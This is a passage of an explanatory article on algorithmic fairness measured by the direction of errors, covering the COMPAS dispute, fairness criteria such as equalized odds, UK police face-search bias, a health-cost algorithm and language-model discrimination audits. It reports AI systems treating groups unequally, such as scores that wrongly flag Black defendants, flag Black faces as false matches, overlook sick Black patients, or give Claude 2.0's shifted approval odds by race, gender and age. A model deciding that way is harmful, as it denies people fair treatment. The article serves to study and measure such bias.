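# Fairness in model decisions measured by the direction and robustness of errors

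## Why equal accuracy can hide unequal treatment

Algorithmic fairness research studies how computer models treat different groups of people when making, or helping officials make, decisions about who gets a loan, a job interview, urgent medical care or release before trial. Researchers mostly compare errors across groups. The simplest comparison is of accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct. A model passes this test if it is right equally often for men and women, or for Black and white defendants. The test is weak because two groups can have the same error rate even when most of the mistakes in one group are refusals of people who deserved approval, and most in the other are approvals of people who did not.

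### The parts of a decision

A model decision is an output that determines or guides what happens to a person, such as approval or refusal, detention or release, or the length of a prison sentence. The true label is the correct answer, such as whether an applicant would repay a loan. It is often unknown, because a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and courts know about new arrests rather than new crimes. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) points out that decision-makers who knew the right answer in every case would not need a model. The usual substitutes for the true label are a close review of a sample of cases, the outcomes of past decisions, or the developers' test data.

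A group is a set of people who share a characteristic such as sex or race. Its base rate is the share of its members for whom the positive label is true, so if 500 of a group's 1,000 loan applicants would repay, its base rate of creditworthiness is 50%. Many models compute a score, and someone sets a threshold, the score at which the decision changes from no to yes. Raising the threshold for loans means fewer defaults but more refusals of applicants who would have repaid.

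A model's decision to approve or refuse a loan has four possible outcomes, because the applicant may or may not be creditworthy. If "creditworthy" is the positive label, a creditworthy applicant is a true positive when the model approves them and a false negative when it refuses them. An uncreditworthy applicant, meaning one who would default, is a false positive when approved and a true negative when refused. The false negative rate is the share of creditworthy applicants, rather than of all applicants, whom the model refuses. The false positive rate is likewise the share of uncreditworthy applicants whom it approves.

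Whether a "positive" prediction helps or harms the person judged depends on the setting. In lending it favors the applicant, but in criminal justice it usually means "will reoffend", so a false positive is the error that harms the person. Cofone and Strandburg call a decision positive whenever it benefits the person judged, which reverses the usual names for criminal risk scores.

### Two groups of loan applicants

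Suppose that 1,000 people in each of two groups apply for a loan, and that half of each group is creditworthy.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy, approved | 350 | 450 |
| Creditworthy, refused | 150 | 50 |
| Not creditworthy, refused | 450 | 350 |
| Not creditworthy, approved | 50 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate (wrongful refusals) | 30% | 10% |
| False positive rate (wrongful approvals) | 10% | 30% |

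The accuracy gap, the difference between the groups in the share of correct decisions, is zero. Yet the model refuses 30% of creditworthy people in group A and only 10% in group B. It approves 400 people in group A and 600 in group B. Creditworthiness can't explain this difference, because the groups have the same base rate and equally many people in each would repay.

The arithmetic behind it is short:

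accuracy = 1 − [base rate × false negative rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

When the base rate is one half, a model is 80% accurate whenever its two error rates add up to 40%, whether they are 20% and 20%, 30% and 10%, or 40% and 0%. Two groups can therefore have the same accuracy but different error rates, and the largest possible difference depends on that accuracy. At 80%, the groups' wrongful-refusal rates can differ by up to 40 percentage points, but at 98% they can differ by at most 4, because the two error rates add up to only 4%.

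Different thresholds alone can produce the pattern in the table. Suppose creditworthy applicants' scores form one bell curve and uncreditworthy applicants' scores form another of equal width, with the same two curves in both groups. A higher threshold for group A and a lower one for group B then yield exactly these error rates, while a common threshold halfway between them would give both groups a rate of about 18% for each type of error. In either case, the score ranks applicants equally well in both groups.

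*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that are more extreme. In the first, two men and two women apply for loans, and one of each can repay. The model approves both men and refuses both women, so its accuracy is 50% for each sex, but it denies a loan to the one creditworthy woman. In the second, a hospital model sorts patients into routine, urgent and emergency cases with 85% accuracy for every group. In one group, all the errors mark routine cases as urgent, which leads to some unnecessary referrals. In another, the errors mark emergencies as routine, and patients may die.

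A wrongful approval can harm the group it appears to favour. Cofone and Strandburg argue that people who receive loans they cannot repay often end up in deeper trouble, and that their defaults then enter the data lenders use to score others in the same group. They also explain that errors tend to lean one way because whoever builds or buys the model weighs their own losses. A lender who worries more about defaults than about lost customers will turn away many people who would have repaid. Some imbalance is defensible, as when criminal courts prefer freeing the guilty to convicting the innocent. But Cofone and Strandburg find it hard to justify a balance between the two kinds of error that differs from group to group, which they call "disparate asymmetry".

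### When the decision is a number

Equal accuracy can also hide unequal treatment when a model predicts an amount, such as a prison sentence, credit limit or salary, rather than a yes or no. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models as judges, gives a hypothetical example in which a model proposes 100 months in prison for male defendants and 200 months for female defendants, while the real sentence is 150 months for both. If accuracy means the average distance from the real sentence, the model is equally accurate for both sexes, since it misses by 50 months each time, even though the women would serve twice as long. The signed error, which is the prediction minus the true value, is −50 months for the men and +50 months for the women.

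Averages of signed errors can also hide mistakes, because opposite errors cancel out. If the model gave half of the women 100 months and the other half 200, their average signed error would be zero even though every sentence would be wrong. An evaluation therefore has to report both the size and the direction of errors.

### The COMPAS dispute

The distinction became a public controversy in 2016 over a risk score called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). American courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, based it on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. None of the questions is about race. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

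ProPublica's May 2016 investigation *Machine Bias* compared the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. It concluded that the software made mistakes about equally often with Black and white defendants, but in very different ways. For example, COMPAS gave an 8 to a Black 18-year-old who had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter from the street and had no new charges two years later. It gave a 3 to a white 41-year-old shoplifter with convictions for armed robbery, who later went to prison for stealing thousands of dollars' worth of electronics.

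The percentages below are calculated from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. ProPublica classified medium and high scores as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
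| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be rated higher-risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to be rated low-risk.

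COMPAS had nearly equal accuracy for white and Black defendants but strongly unequal errors. Unlike in the loan example, accuracy was not exactly equal, because the share of all predictions that were correct was about 3 points higher for white defendants. ProPublica wrote that COMPAS "correctly predicted recidivism" at roughly the same rate, 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants, but those figures are the shares of higher-risk ratings that proved right, and they leave out everyone with a low score. ProPublica also reported how often the higher-scored of two defendants proved the worse risk, and this was almost identical, at 62.5% for white and 62.3% for Black defendants.

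Northpointe replied that the score was equally accurate for both races, citing curves that showed how well the scores separated reoffenders from the rest. It also argued that the predictions were equally reliable, because a higher-risk rating was about as likely to prove right for a Black defendant as for a white one, a property called predictive parity. The company said the different error rates were what any unbiased score would produce for groups with different distributions of risk. Now called Equivant, it still maintains in its *Response to ProPublica* that statistical mistakes led the journalists to a false conclusion.

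The two positions rely on different denominators. A judge wants to know how often a rating is right among defendants who receive it, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how often people like him are rated dangerous anyway. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. The two shares are easy to confuse, and ProPublica did so in the same article, describing the 45% as a share of Black defendants rated higher risk when it is a share of Black defendants who did not reoffend. Among Black defendants rated higher risk, 37% did not reoffend, compared with 41% of white defendants with the same rating, so the judge's denominator slightly reverses the gap.

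Northpointe also objected to the threshold, arguing that counting medium scores as higher risk inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* responded that the disparity grew when only high scores were counted, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to get such a score. ProPublica accepted that base rates would lead one to expect more Black defendants in the higher-risk category, since as a group they were more likely to be arrested again. But it reported that a Black defendant was still 45% more likely to get a higher score than a white defendant of the same age, sex, criminal history and later record. Northpointe also disputed the statistical model behind that figure.

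One of ProPublica's arguments was that COMPAS overestimated Black defendants' risk and underestimated white defendants', because it rated 59% of Black defendants higher risk when 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants when 39% did. But *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the dataset was built that had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. If the correction removes the same proportion of reoffenders from both races and at every score, roughly 56% of Black defendants were rated higher risk and 42% reoffended, compared with 32% and 31% of white defendants, so the underestimate for white defendants disappears. ProPublica's central finding stands because the false positive and false negative rates hardly change, as the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among those who did.

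*Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) cautions that the debate over race and risk assessment draws largely on this single study of one tool in one county. A 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army, from which ProPublica took its method of tabulating errors, had hinted at a similar disparity elsewhere. It covered 532 men in a work-release programme and a different risk score, which wrongly classed 42.7% of the African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of the white men.

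Mathematicians and computer scientists soon showed that when base rates differ, an imperfect score cannot in general satisfy both sides' ideas of fairness, a result reflected in the title of a later article, *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. *Bias in the Machine?* concludes that the dispute was really about which idea of fairness should govern decisions about liberty, not about a technical question. The answer may well vary with the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that missed cases may matter most in a screening test that only triggers a second look, whereas for detention the error to equalise is the false positive, meaning a person held who would not have offended.

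### Decisions that change too easily

Error rates, however finely divided, record only the outcome of each decision. In the loan example, two groups could match in all four counts even if the refused applicants in one group scored far below the threshold and those in the other scored just under it. In the second group, a typing error or a different first name on the form would turn many of the refusals into approvals. Those applicants' results therefore depend partly on accident, which the error rates don't show.

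Hu and colleagues measure unequal accuracy, systematic leaning for or against people with some characteristic, and how often the sentence a model gives changes when a legally irrelevant detail of the case does. They found all three problems widespread in the language models they tested. How fairly a model treats a group therefore depends on how often it errs, which way it errs, and how easily its decision changes, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others.

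## Direction of errors in classifiers

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as "approve" and "refuse". This one can make two kinds of error, wrongly approving and wrongly refusing, which researchers compare between groups in several ways. Some measures divide the number of errors of one kind by the number of people who should have been approved or refused, some by the number of errors of the other kind, and some by the number of people in the group. The measures can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same model.

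### Error rates and error ratios

With TP, FN, FP and TN for the numbers of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives in one group, the two error rates from the loan example are:

false negative rate = FN / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

The false negative gap is group A's false negative rate minus group B's, which in the loan example is 30% − 10% = +20 percentage points. The false positive gap, calculated the same way, is 10% − 30% = −20 points. Both gaps put group A at a disadvantage, because its creditworthy members are denied loans more often than group B's and its uncreditworthy members are approved less often.

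Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, turned the comparison of error rates into two widely used criteria. Write Y for the true label and Ŷ for the model's decision, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Equalized odds requires that

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | group A, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | group B, Y = y), for both y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires that creditworthy people have the same chance of approval in both groups, and that uncreditworthy people also have the same chance in both groups. Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates only for people with y = 1, the outcome that people want to be credited with, such as repaying a loan. The loan model fails both criteria. It approves 70% of creditworthy people in group A and 90% in group B, and 10% of uncreditworthy people in group A and 30% in group B.

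A perfect model always satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, even when base rates differ. It can fail demographic parity, an older criterion that requires equal approval rates across groups regardless of how many applicants in each group would repay. Hardt and colleagues also argue that their criteria make the lender bear the losses from poor prediction, which gives it a reason to collect better data on the groups it predicts badly. They tested the criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people when everyone faced the same cut-off. A lender can satisfy equal opportunity by choosing a separate cut-off for each group. Equalized odds usually also requires the lender to approve, at random, a fixed share of the people whose scores fall between two cut-offs.

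In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) define treatment equality as having the same ratio of false negatives to false positives (FN/FP) in both groups. In the loan example, the ratio is 150/50 = 3 for group A and 50/150 = 1/3 for group B. Berk and colleagues interpret a model that makes two false negatives for every false positive as treating a false positive as twice as bad as a false negative.

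Because this ratio uses counts, it moves with the base rate:

FN / FP = (base rate × false negative rate) / ((1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Berk and colleagues use invented parole figures to show that a model can satisfy equalized odds and still have a different ratio of false negatives to false positives for each group. A positive is a failure on parole. Half of 1,000 women fail, and the model makes 200 false negatives and 200 false positives. Two-thirds of 1,500 men fail, and the model makes 400 false negatives and 200 false positives. The false negative and false positive rates are both 40% for each sex, but the ratio is 1 for women and 2 for men.

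The ratio also doesn't reflect the number of errors. A group with 3 false negatives and 1 false positive has the same ratio as an equally large group with 300 and 100. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) also objects that Berk and colleagues name no moral principle that the criterion serves. They do say that unequal ratios can be a problem in themselves, but they don't explain why.

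### Signed errors and how they cancel

If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, every false positive has a signed error of +1 and every false negative one of −1, so for a group of n people

mean signed error = (FP − FN) / n

A group's false positives minus its false negatives, divided by the group's size, equals the share of the group that the model approves minus the base rate, which is the share that deserves approval. For group A this is (50 − 150)/1,000 = −0.10, so the approval rate is 10 percentage points below the base rate. For group B it is +0.10, so the approval rate is 10 points above the base rate.

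Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, built four measures on the same idea. They were working on recommender systems, which predict how much a user will like a film or a course, and they wanted to detect a system that steers women away from science courses they would enjoy. Write e for a group's average prediction minus its average true rating of one item. Their measures for that item are:

- value unfairness: |e(A) − e(B)|
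- absolute unfairness: | |e(A)| − |e(B)| |
- underestimation unfairness: |max(0, −e(A)) − max(0, −e(B))|
- overestimation unfairness: |max(0, e(A)) − max(0, e(B))|

Yao and Huang average each measure over all items. Underestimation matters most when a missed recommendation harms the user, as when a gifted student never hears of a course. Overestimation matters when each extra recommendation takes up the user's time. In their simulations with 400 students and 300 courses, unfairness appeared when the data included few women who excel at science or when women had rated few science courses, and it was worse when both were true.

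Treating the loan as a single item gives the values in the last four rows of this table.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 30% | 10% | +20 points |
| False positive rate | 10% | 30% | −20 points |
| Share of creditworthy people approved (equal opportunity) | 70% | 90% | −20 points |
| FN/FP (treatment equality) | 3 | 1/3 | Ratios differ ninefold |
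| Mean signed error (value unfairness) | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0.20 |
| Size of mean signed error (absolute unfairness) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Underestimation | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Overestimation | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Absolute unfairness is zero because it ignores the sign of the error. The signed measures still miss errors that cancel, as in the sentencing example. Among the women in the parole example, 200 false positives cancel 200 false negatives, so the mean signed error is zero although the model is wrong about 40% of them. All four of Yao and Huang's measures first average within the group, so they would give the same result for these women as for a group that the model predicts perfectly.

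The same averaging undermines an example in "Beyond Parity", in which a system's ratings for women are off by 2 points in either direction while its ratings for men stay within 1 point. The paper concludes that absolute unfairness would be high while value unfairness might be low. This can't happen under its formulas, because the gap between two absolute values is never larger than the gap between the signed values. To catch such a case, an evaluator has to add up individual overestimates and underestimates separately before comparing groups. For yes-or-no decisions, that means reporting FP/n and FN/n side by side.

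### Which error does the harm

Which error is harmful depends on how a model is used, as lending and criminal justice show. In fraud detection, a positive means "suspicious", so a false positive blocks an honest customer's card. When a charity uses a model to find people who need help, a false negative leaves someone without that help. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* notes that a false negative in a bail decision is good for the offender. The public may see it differently, since it can mean releasing someone dangerous.

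The same error can harm or benefit a person, depending on how officials use the score. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, imagines officials using COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Because Black defendants have a higher false positive rate, a larger share of those never rearrested would receive money than among white defendants. Equalising the rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants than for white ones, and fewer Black defendants would receive the money. An evaluator therefore needs to decide which errors harm people before comparing how often they occur, and to decide again if officials change how they use the score.

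### Hellman's argument for the error ratio

Hellman (2020), a law professor, makes the fullest argument that the balance of errors matters to fairness in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. She measures this balance as the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, whereas Berk and colleagues use counts. She calls equality of her ratio between groups "error ratio parity". In the loan example, the ratio is 1/3 for group A and 3 for group B. For COMPAS, it is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

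Hellman first sets aside the property that Northpointe relied on, that a rating is equally likely to prove right in each group. In her view, this property concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to treat them. She gives the example of an exam on which, for both sexes, about 75% of students who get an A are well prepared and about 70% of those who get a C are unprepared. Yet 22 of the 38 prepared men (58%) get a C, compared with 6 of the 66 prepared women (9%). Prepared men are therefore much more likely to get a worse grade than they deserve, even though each grade is equally reliable for both sexes.

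Her positive argument runs as follows:

1. Every imperfect test makes both kinds of error, and its designer must decide how to weigh them. Airport security accepts many needless searches rather than miss a terrorist. Criminal courts, in the jurist William Blackstone's phrase, would rather let ten guilty people escape than have one innocent suffer.
2. A designer can state that decision as a level of confidence ("convict only if guilt is beyond reasonable doubt") or as a ratio of errors ("ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction"). These are two ways of expressing one rule.
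3. A court that demanded proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants, but convicted Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, would be treating people differently by race.
4. A court that applied different error ratios to the two races would therefore be doing so as well.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a confidence level and an error ratio are interchangeable, which Hellman herself limits. Suppose the police arrest the first 100 people they meet on the street. A court applying its usual standard of proof would acquit nearly all of them, and its ratio of errors would be far from ten to one. The two versions of the rule match only for people with the same evidence against them. A group's error rates combine people with strong and weak evidence against them, so two groups can have different error ratios under the same rule.

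Hellman concludes that unequal ratios give reason to suspect unfairness, particularly when the group that fares worse has suffered discrimination before, but don't amount to unfairness. One reason for suspicion is that the data may be wrong, since arrest records reflect where police patrol as well as who commits crimes. Another is what she calls compounding injustice. If Black children attended worse schools and left earlier, a model that treats little schooling as a sign of risk may be accurate, but it uses one wrong done to them to justify another. A large gap in the ratio is then a reason to spend money on checking the data, and to hesitate before using the score at all. This conclusion is much weaker than the one the numbered argument seemed to support, but it is harder to refute.

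### Unequal errors without unfairness

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that error rates are a poor measure of fairness. They consider a court that estimates each defendant's risk as accurately as it can and detains everyone above one threshold. The court holds all defendants to the same standard, but each group's false positive rate depends on how many of its members fall just above the threshold, far above it or far below it. If risk is distributed differently across groups, their error rates will generally differ too. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because the error rate is an average that includes people far from the margin at which the court decides. To equalise the rates, the court would have to detain some low-risk members of one group or release some high-risk members of another.

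Long makes the point from the perspective of the person who suffers the error. A teacher grades two sections of a class. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, 2 of them wrong, and 20 Bs in section 2, 4 of them wrong, so a B is correct 80% of the time in both sections. But 10% of the papers that deserve an A get a B in section 1, compared with 40% in section 2. Filbert, who wrote one of the misgraded papers in section 2, complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade.

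Long's reply has three premises. First, Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there and a B would have carried the same 20% risk of error. Second, if an inequality gives nobody in a group reason to prefer being in the other, nobody in that group has a complaint of unfairness based on it. Third, if nobody has a complaint, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair. Long adds that equalising the rates would mean raising grades in section 2 merely because it contains more B papers, and that nobody would call this fair.

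Long's example has a flaw he doesn't mention. By his figures, an A is correct 90% of the time in section 1 but only 60% of the time in section 2, so the grades don't mean the same thing in both sections. Fixing this strengthens his case. If an A were also correct 90% of the time in section 2, the teacher would have to give about 24 Bs there, and nearly half of the papers that deserve an A would get a B.

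Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further and removes the difference in base rates. Each person receives a coin with a label that correctly states its chance of landing heads, and chance decides who goes to room A and who to room B. The algorithm reads each label, takes the number as its score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Nobody could make better predictions, and the algorithm ignores the rooms altogether. Suppose the coins land exactly as often as their labels indicate:

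| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False positive rate / false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |

The algorithm violates equalized odds, equal opportunity, treatment equality and error ratio parity, yet it treats nobody unfairly because of their room. Hedden concludes that none of these criteria is a necessary condition of fairness. Only calibration within groups remains as a possible necessary condition. It requires, for example, that 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 in each group turn out positive.

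Like calibration within groups, the mean signed error of the scores is not open to Hedden's objection. It is zero in both rooms, because the average score is 0.5 and half of the coins land heads, while the mean signed error of the yes-or-no predictions is +0.10 in room A and zero in room B. Any score that is calibrated within groups has a mean signed error of zero in each group. If a model produces probabilities, an evaluator can therefore test the direction of their errors without raising the objection. A mean over a whole group misses errors that cancel, so the test has to cover each range of scores separately.

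### Replies

Hedden says that his rooms differ from races and sexes in ways that matter. Nobody has oppressed people for being in room B, and the rooms don't affect the coins. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They argue that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. If they are right, a criterion that is unnecessary for coin flips might still be necessary in court, so the coin case wouldn't show that it is never necessary. Their thesis doesn't by itself establish which criteria are necessary when the predictions are about people.

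Hedden also concedes that real groups with equal base rates probably have similar distributions of risk, unlike his two rooms. So when base rates are equal, as in the loan example, infra-marginality can't easily explain a wide gap in error rates. More likely causes are different thresholds or a score that works less well for one group.

Long's argument also depends on holding Filbert's paper fixed. His risk is the same in both sections if he takes that paper with him. But the false positive rates differ because the A papers in section 2 look more like B papers to this teacher. That may be chance, or section 2 may have had a worse instructor, who never taught the style that the teacher rewards. In that case, a student who deserved an A has a complaint even though the same paper would face the same risk in the other section. This is a classroom example of Hellman's compounding injustice. Long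 leaves some room for it, since he accepts that unequal rates are often a symptom of unfairness elsewhere, and that a high rate of needless detention can harm a whole community.

Calibration is also not a safe substitute for looking at errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring their income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants from poor areas. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that calibration isn't necessary for fairness either, because nobody thinks a human recruiter is biased merely for lacking it.

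The critics' own standard can still reveal errors that run in one direction. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that in Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. A woman with a seven was about as risky as a man with a five. Because the score leaves out sex, it overstates women's risk at every level.

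Scholars also disagree about whose losses count. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that most victims of violent crime know the offender, so detaining dangerous people mainly protects the defendants' own communities. A single well-chosen threshold could then be best for each community considered separately. Hellman responds that if the exam in her example wrongly gives many well-prepared men a C, less prepared men who never took it will face weaker competition for jobs, but that doesn't make the exam fair to the men who did take it.

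*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports results consistent with work on less discriminatory models, which suggests that a court can reduce false positives without necessarily adding false negatives. Yet both sides tend to talk as if the only remedy were to move a threshold and trade one error for the other. Hellman considers better prediction the most promising remedy, and would let a model use race to determine which facts are informative. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among Black ones.

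Hardt and colleagues show why statistics alone can't settle such arguments. They construct two cases. In one, the best score adjusts people's estimated chances of repaying using race itself, or a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses only their wealth, which directly affects whether they can repay and happens to differ by race. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second. Yet the joint distribution of scores, races and outcomes is identical in the two cases, so any test that uses only those three things gives the same result for both. An evaluator who finds a gap therefore has to look for its cause by checking whether the thresholds differ, whether a score means the same thing in each group, what information the score uses, and whether the recorded outcome is the right one.

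### Police face search in the UK

Infra-marginality does not explain away every gap. British police can compare a picture of a suspect, for instance from a security camera, with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to test the software. Results became public in December 2025. A news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, quotes these false positive identification rates from tests at a lower setting of the system:

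| Subjects | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |

Another report in the AI Incident Database adds that false positives were particularly common for Black women. The NPL's test of a different system, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, explains that the false positive rate covers only people who have no picture on the list the software searches, so any match for them is wrong. The rate for Black subjects was more than 100 times the rate for white subjects.

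When false match rates differ between groups, a match can be far weaker evidence for one group than for another. Suppose that, in every group, one search in ten is for a person who is in the database, and that the software finds all of those people. Then a third of the searches that return a match for a Black subject would be false alarms, compared with about 0.4% for a white subject. Long and Hedden object to treating unequal error rates as unfair when a score means the same thing for everyone, but in this example a match would not mean the same thing for both groups.

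The calculation also leaves out the person harmed. When the software wrongly matches a picture of a suspect who isn't in the database, suspicion falls on someone else whose custody photograph looks similar.

Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. An investigator may accept some false matches to get a longer list of candidates. The harm falls on the people listed, and the NPL's figures suggest that they would not be a random sample of the public.

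In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy head of the ICO, Britain's data regulator, called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator about the bias earlier. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, said that police had used the technology without adequate safeguards. According to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, the Home Office had bought a new algorithm that independent testers found to have no statistically significant bias, and planned to test it early in 2026. "No statistically significant bias" is hard to interpret without the underlying numbers, because a small test can fail to detect a large difference. For example, if the true false match rate were 0.04%, 1,000 searches would produce fewer than one false match on average.

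### When the recorded label is wrong

Every measure in this section compares decisions with a recorded label. If the label is skewed, the measures can fail to detect that a model's errors are all in the same direction. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias. In criminal justice the usual label is a new arrest, and police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, especially minor offences such as drug use.

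Suppose 400 people in each of two groups commit a crime after release, and the police arrest 300 in one group and 200 in the other. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would show no errors when measured against arrests, but it would miss 25% of the actual offenders in the heavily policed group and 50% in the other. Long accepts that this problem probably affects COMPAS. If judges read the score as the risk of a new crime when it measures the risk of a new arrest, it is miscalibrated for their purpose, however well it predicts arrests. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime instead, where researchers believe the distortion is smaller.

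In health care, researchers have been able to check the label against a measure closer to the truth. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial score that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The score did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's treatment in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. At the hospital they studied, patients in the top 3% of scores automatically became candidates for this extra care.

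Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so an auditor with only the billing records would have found the score well calibrated. Obermeyer and colleagues also had medical records, and found that at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Health care providers had been spending about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The model learned that pattern and ranked Black patients as lower need.

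Because the programme offered help, the harmful errors were false negatives, in which sick people scored too low to be selected, and these fell mainly on Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected, the Black share of those automatically selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. A single threshold and a calibrated score did not prevent this because both were fair only with respect to cost.

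As a remedy, the researchers worked with the manufacturer to train a version that predicted a different label, a combination of cost and health. With this version, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients with the same score was 84% smaller. Even a count of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of health, because someone who rarely sees a doctor receives fewer diagnoses. If that is more common among Black patients, the original score understated their needs by more than the study could measure.

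## Direction of errors in language model decisions

People can ask a language model such as ChatGPT whether to interview an applicant, grant a visa or send someone to prison, and often nobody knows the right answer. An applicant invented for an audit never starts work, so the auditor can't count false positives or false negatives. Auditors can instead give the model a matched pair, two inputs that are identical except for one detail such as the applicant's name, and see which gets the better answer. They can also ask questions that have a known right answer and check whether the wrong answers tend to favor one group.

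If the two cases in a matched pair differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter, different answers can't both be right, but the pair doesn't show which one is wrong. A model that approves women more often than otherwise identical men may be approving women it should refuse or refusing men it should approve. Matched pairs therefore measure the direction of errors only for one group relative to the other.

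### The discrimination score

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) developed an early measure of this kind at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They had a language model write yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether to grant parole or award a scholarship, and kept 70 in which "yes" was good for the person. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 9,450 questions. In a second version, they used a name to suggest race and gender instead of stating them.

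The researchers recorded how probable the model made each answer, and converted this to log odds:

log odds = ln(probability of yes / probability of no)

A regression then estimated each characteristic's discrimination score, which is how much it raised or lowered the log odds of a "yes" compared with the baseline, a 60-year-old white man. A score of zero means no difference, and a positive score means the group is more likely to get a "yes". Subtracting the baseline's average log odds from the group's gives almost the same result.

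If the baseline has a 50% chance of a yes, a score of +1 raises the chance to 73%. If the baseline already has a 95% chance, the same score raises it only to about 98%. The score therefore doesn't measure how many decisions would change.

In tests, Claude 2.0 gave women, non-binary people and people who were not white higher probabilities of a good outcome, and people over 60 lower ones. The race and gender effects were smaller when names were the only sign of race and gender, and the effect for Black people was then no longer statistically significant. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal, or asking it to think about how to avoid discrimination, removed most of the differences. Claude 2.0 is long out of date, but most later hiring studies found differences in the same direction.

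### BBQ and the direction of stereotyped answers

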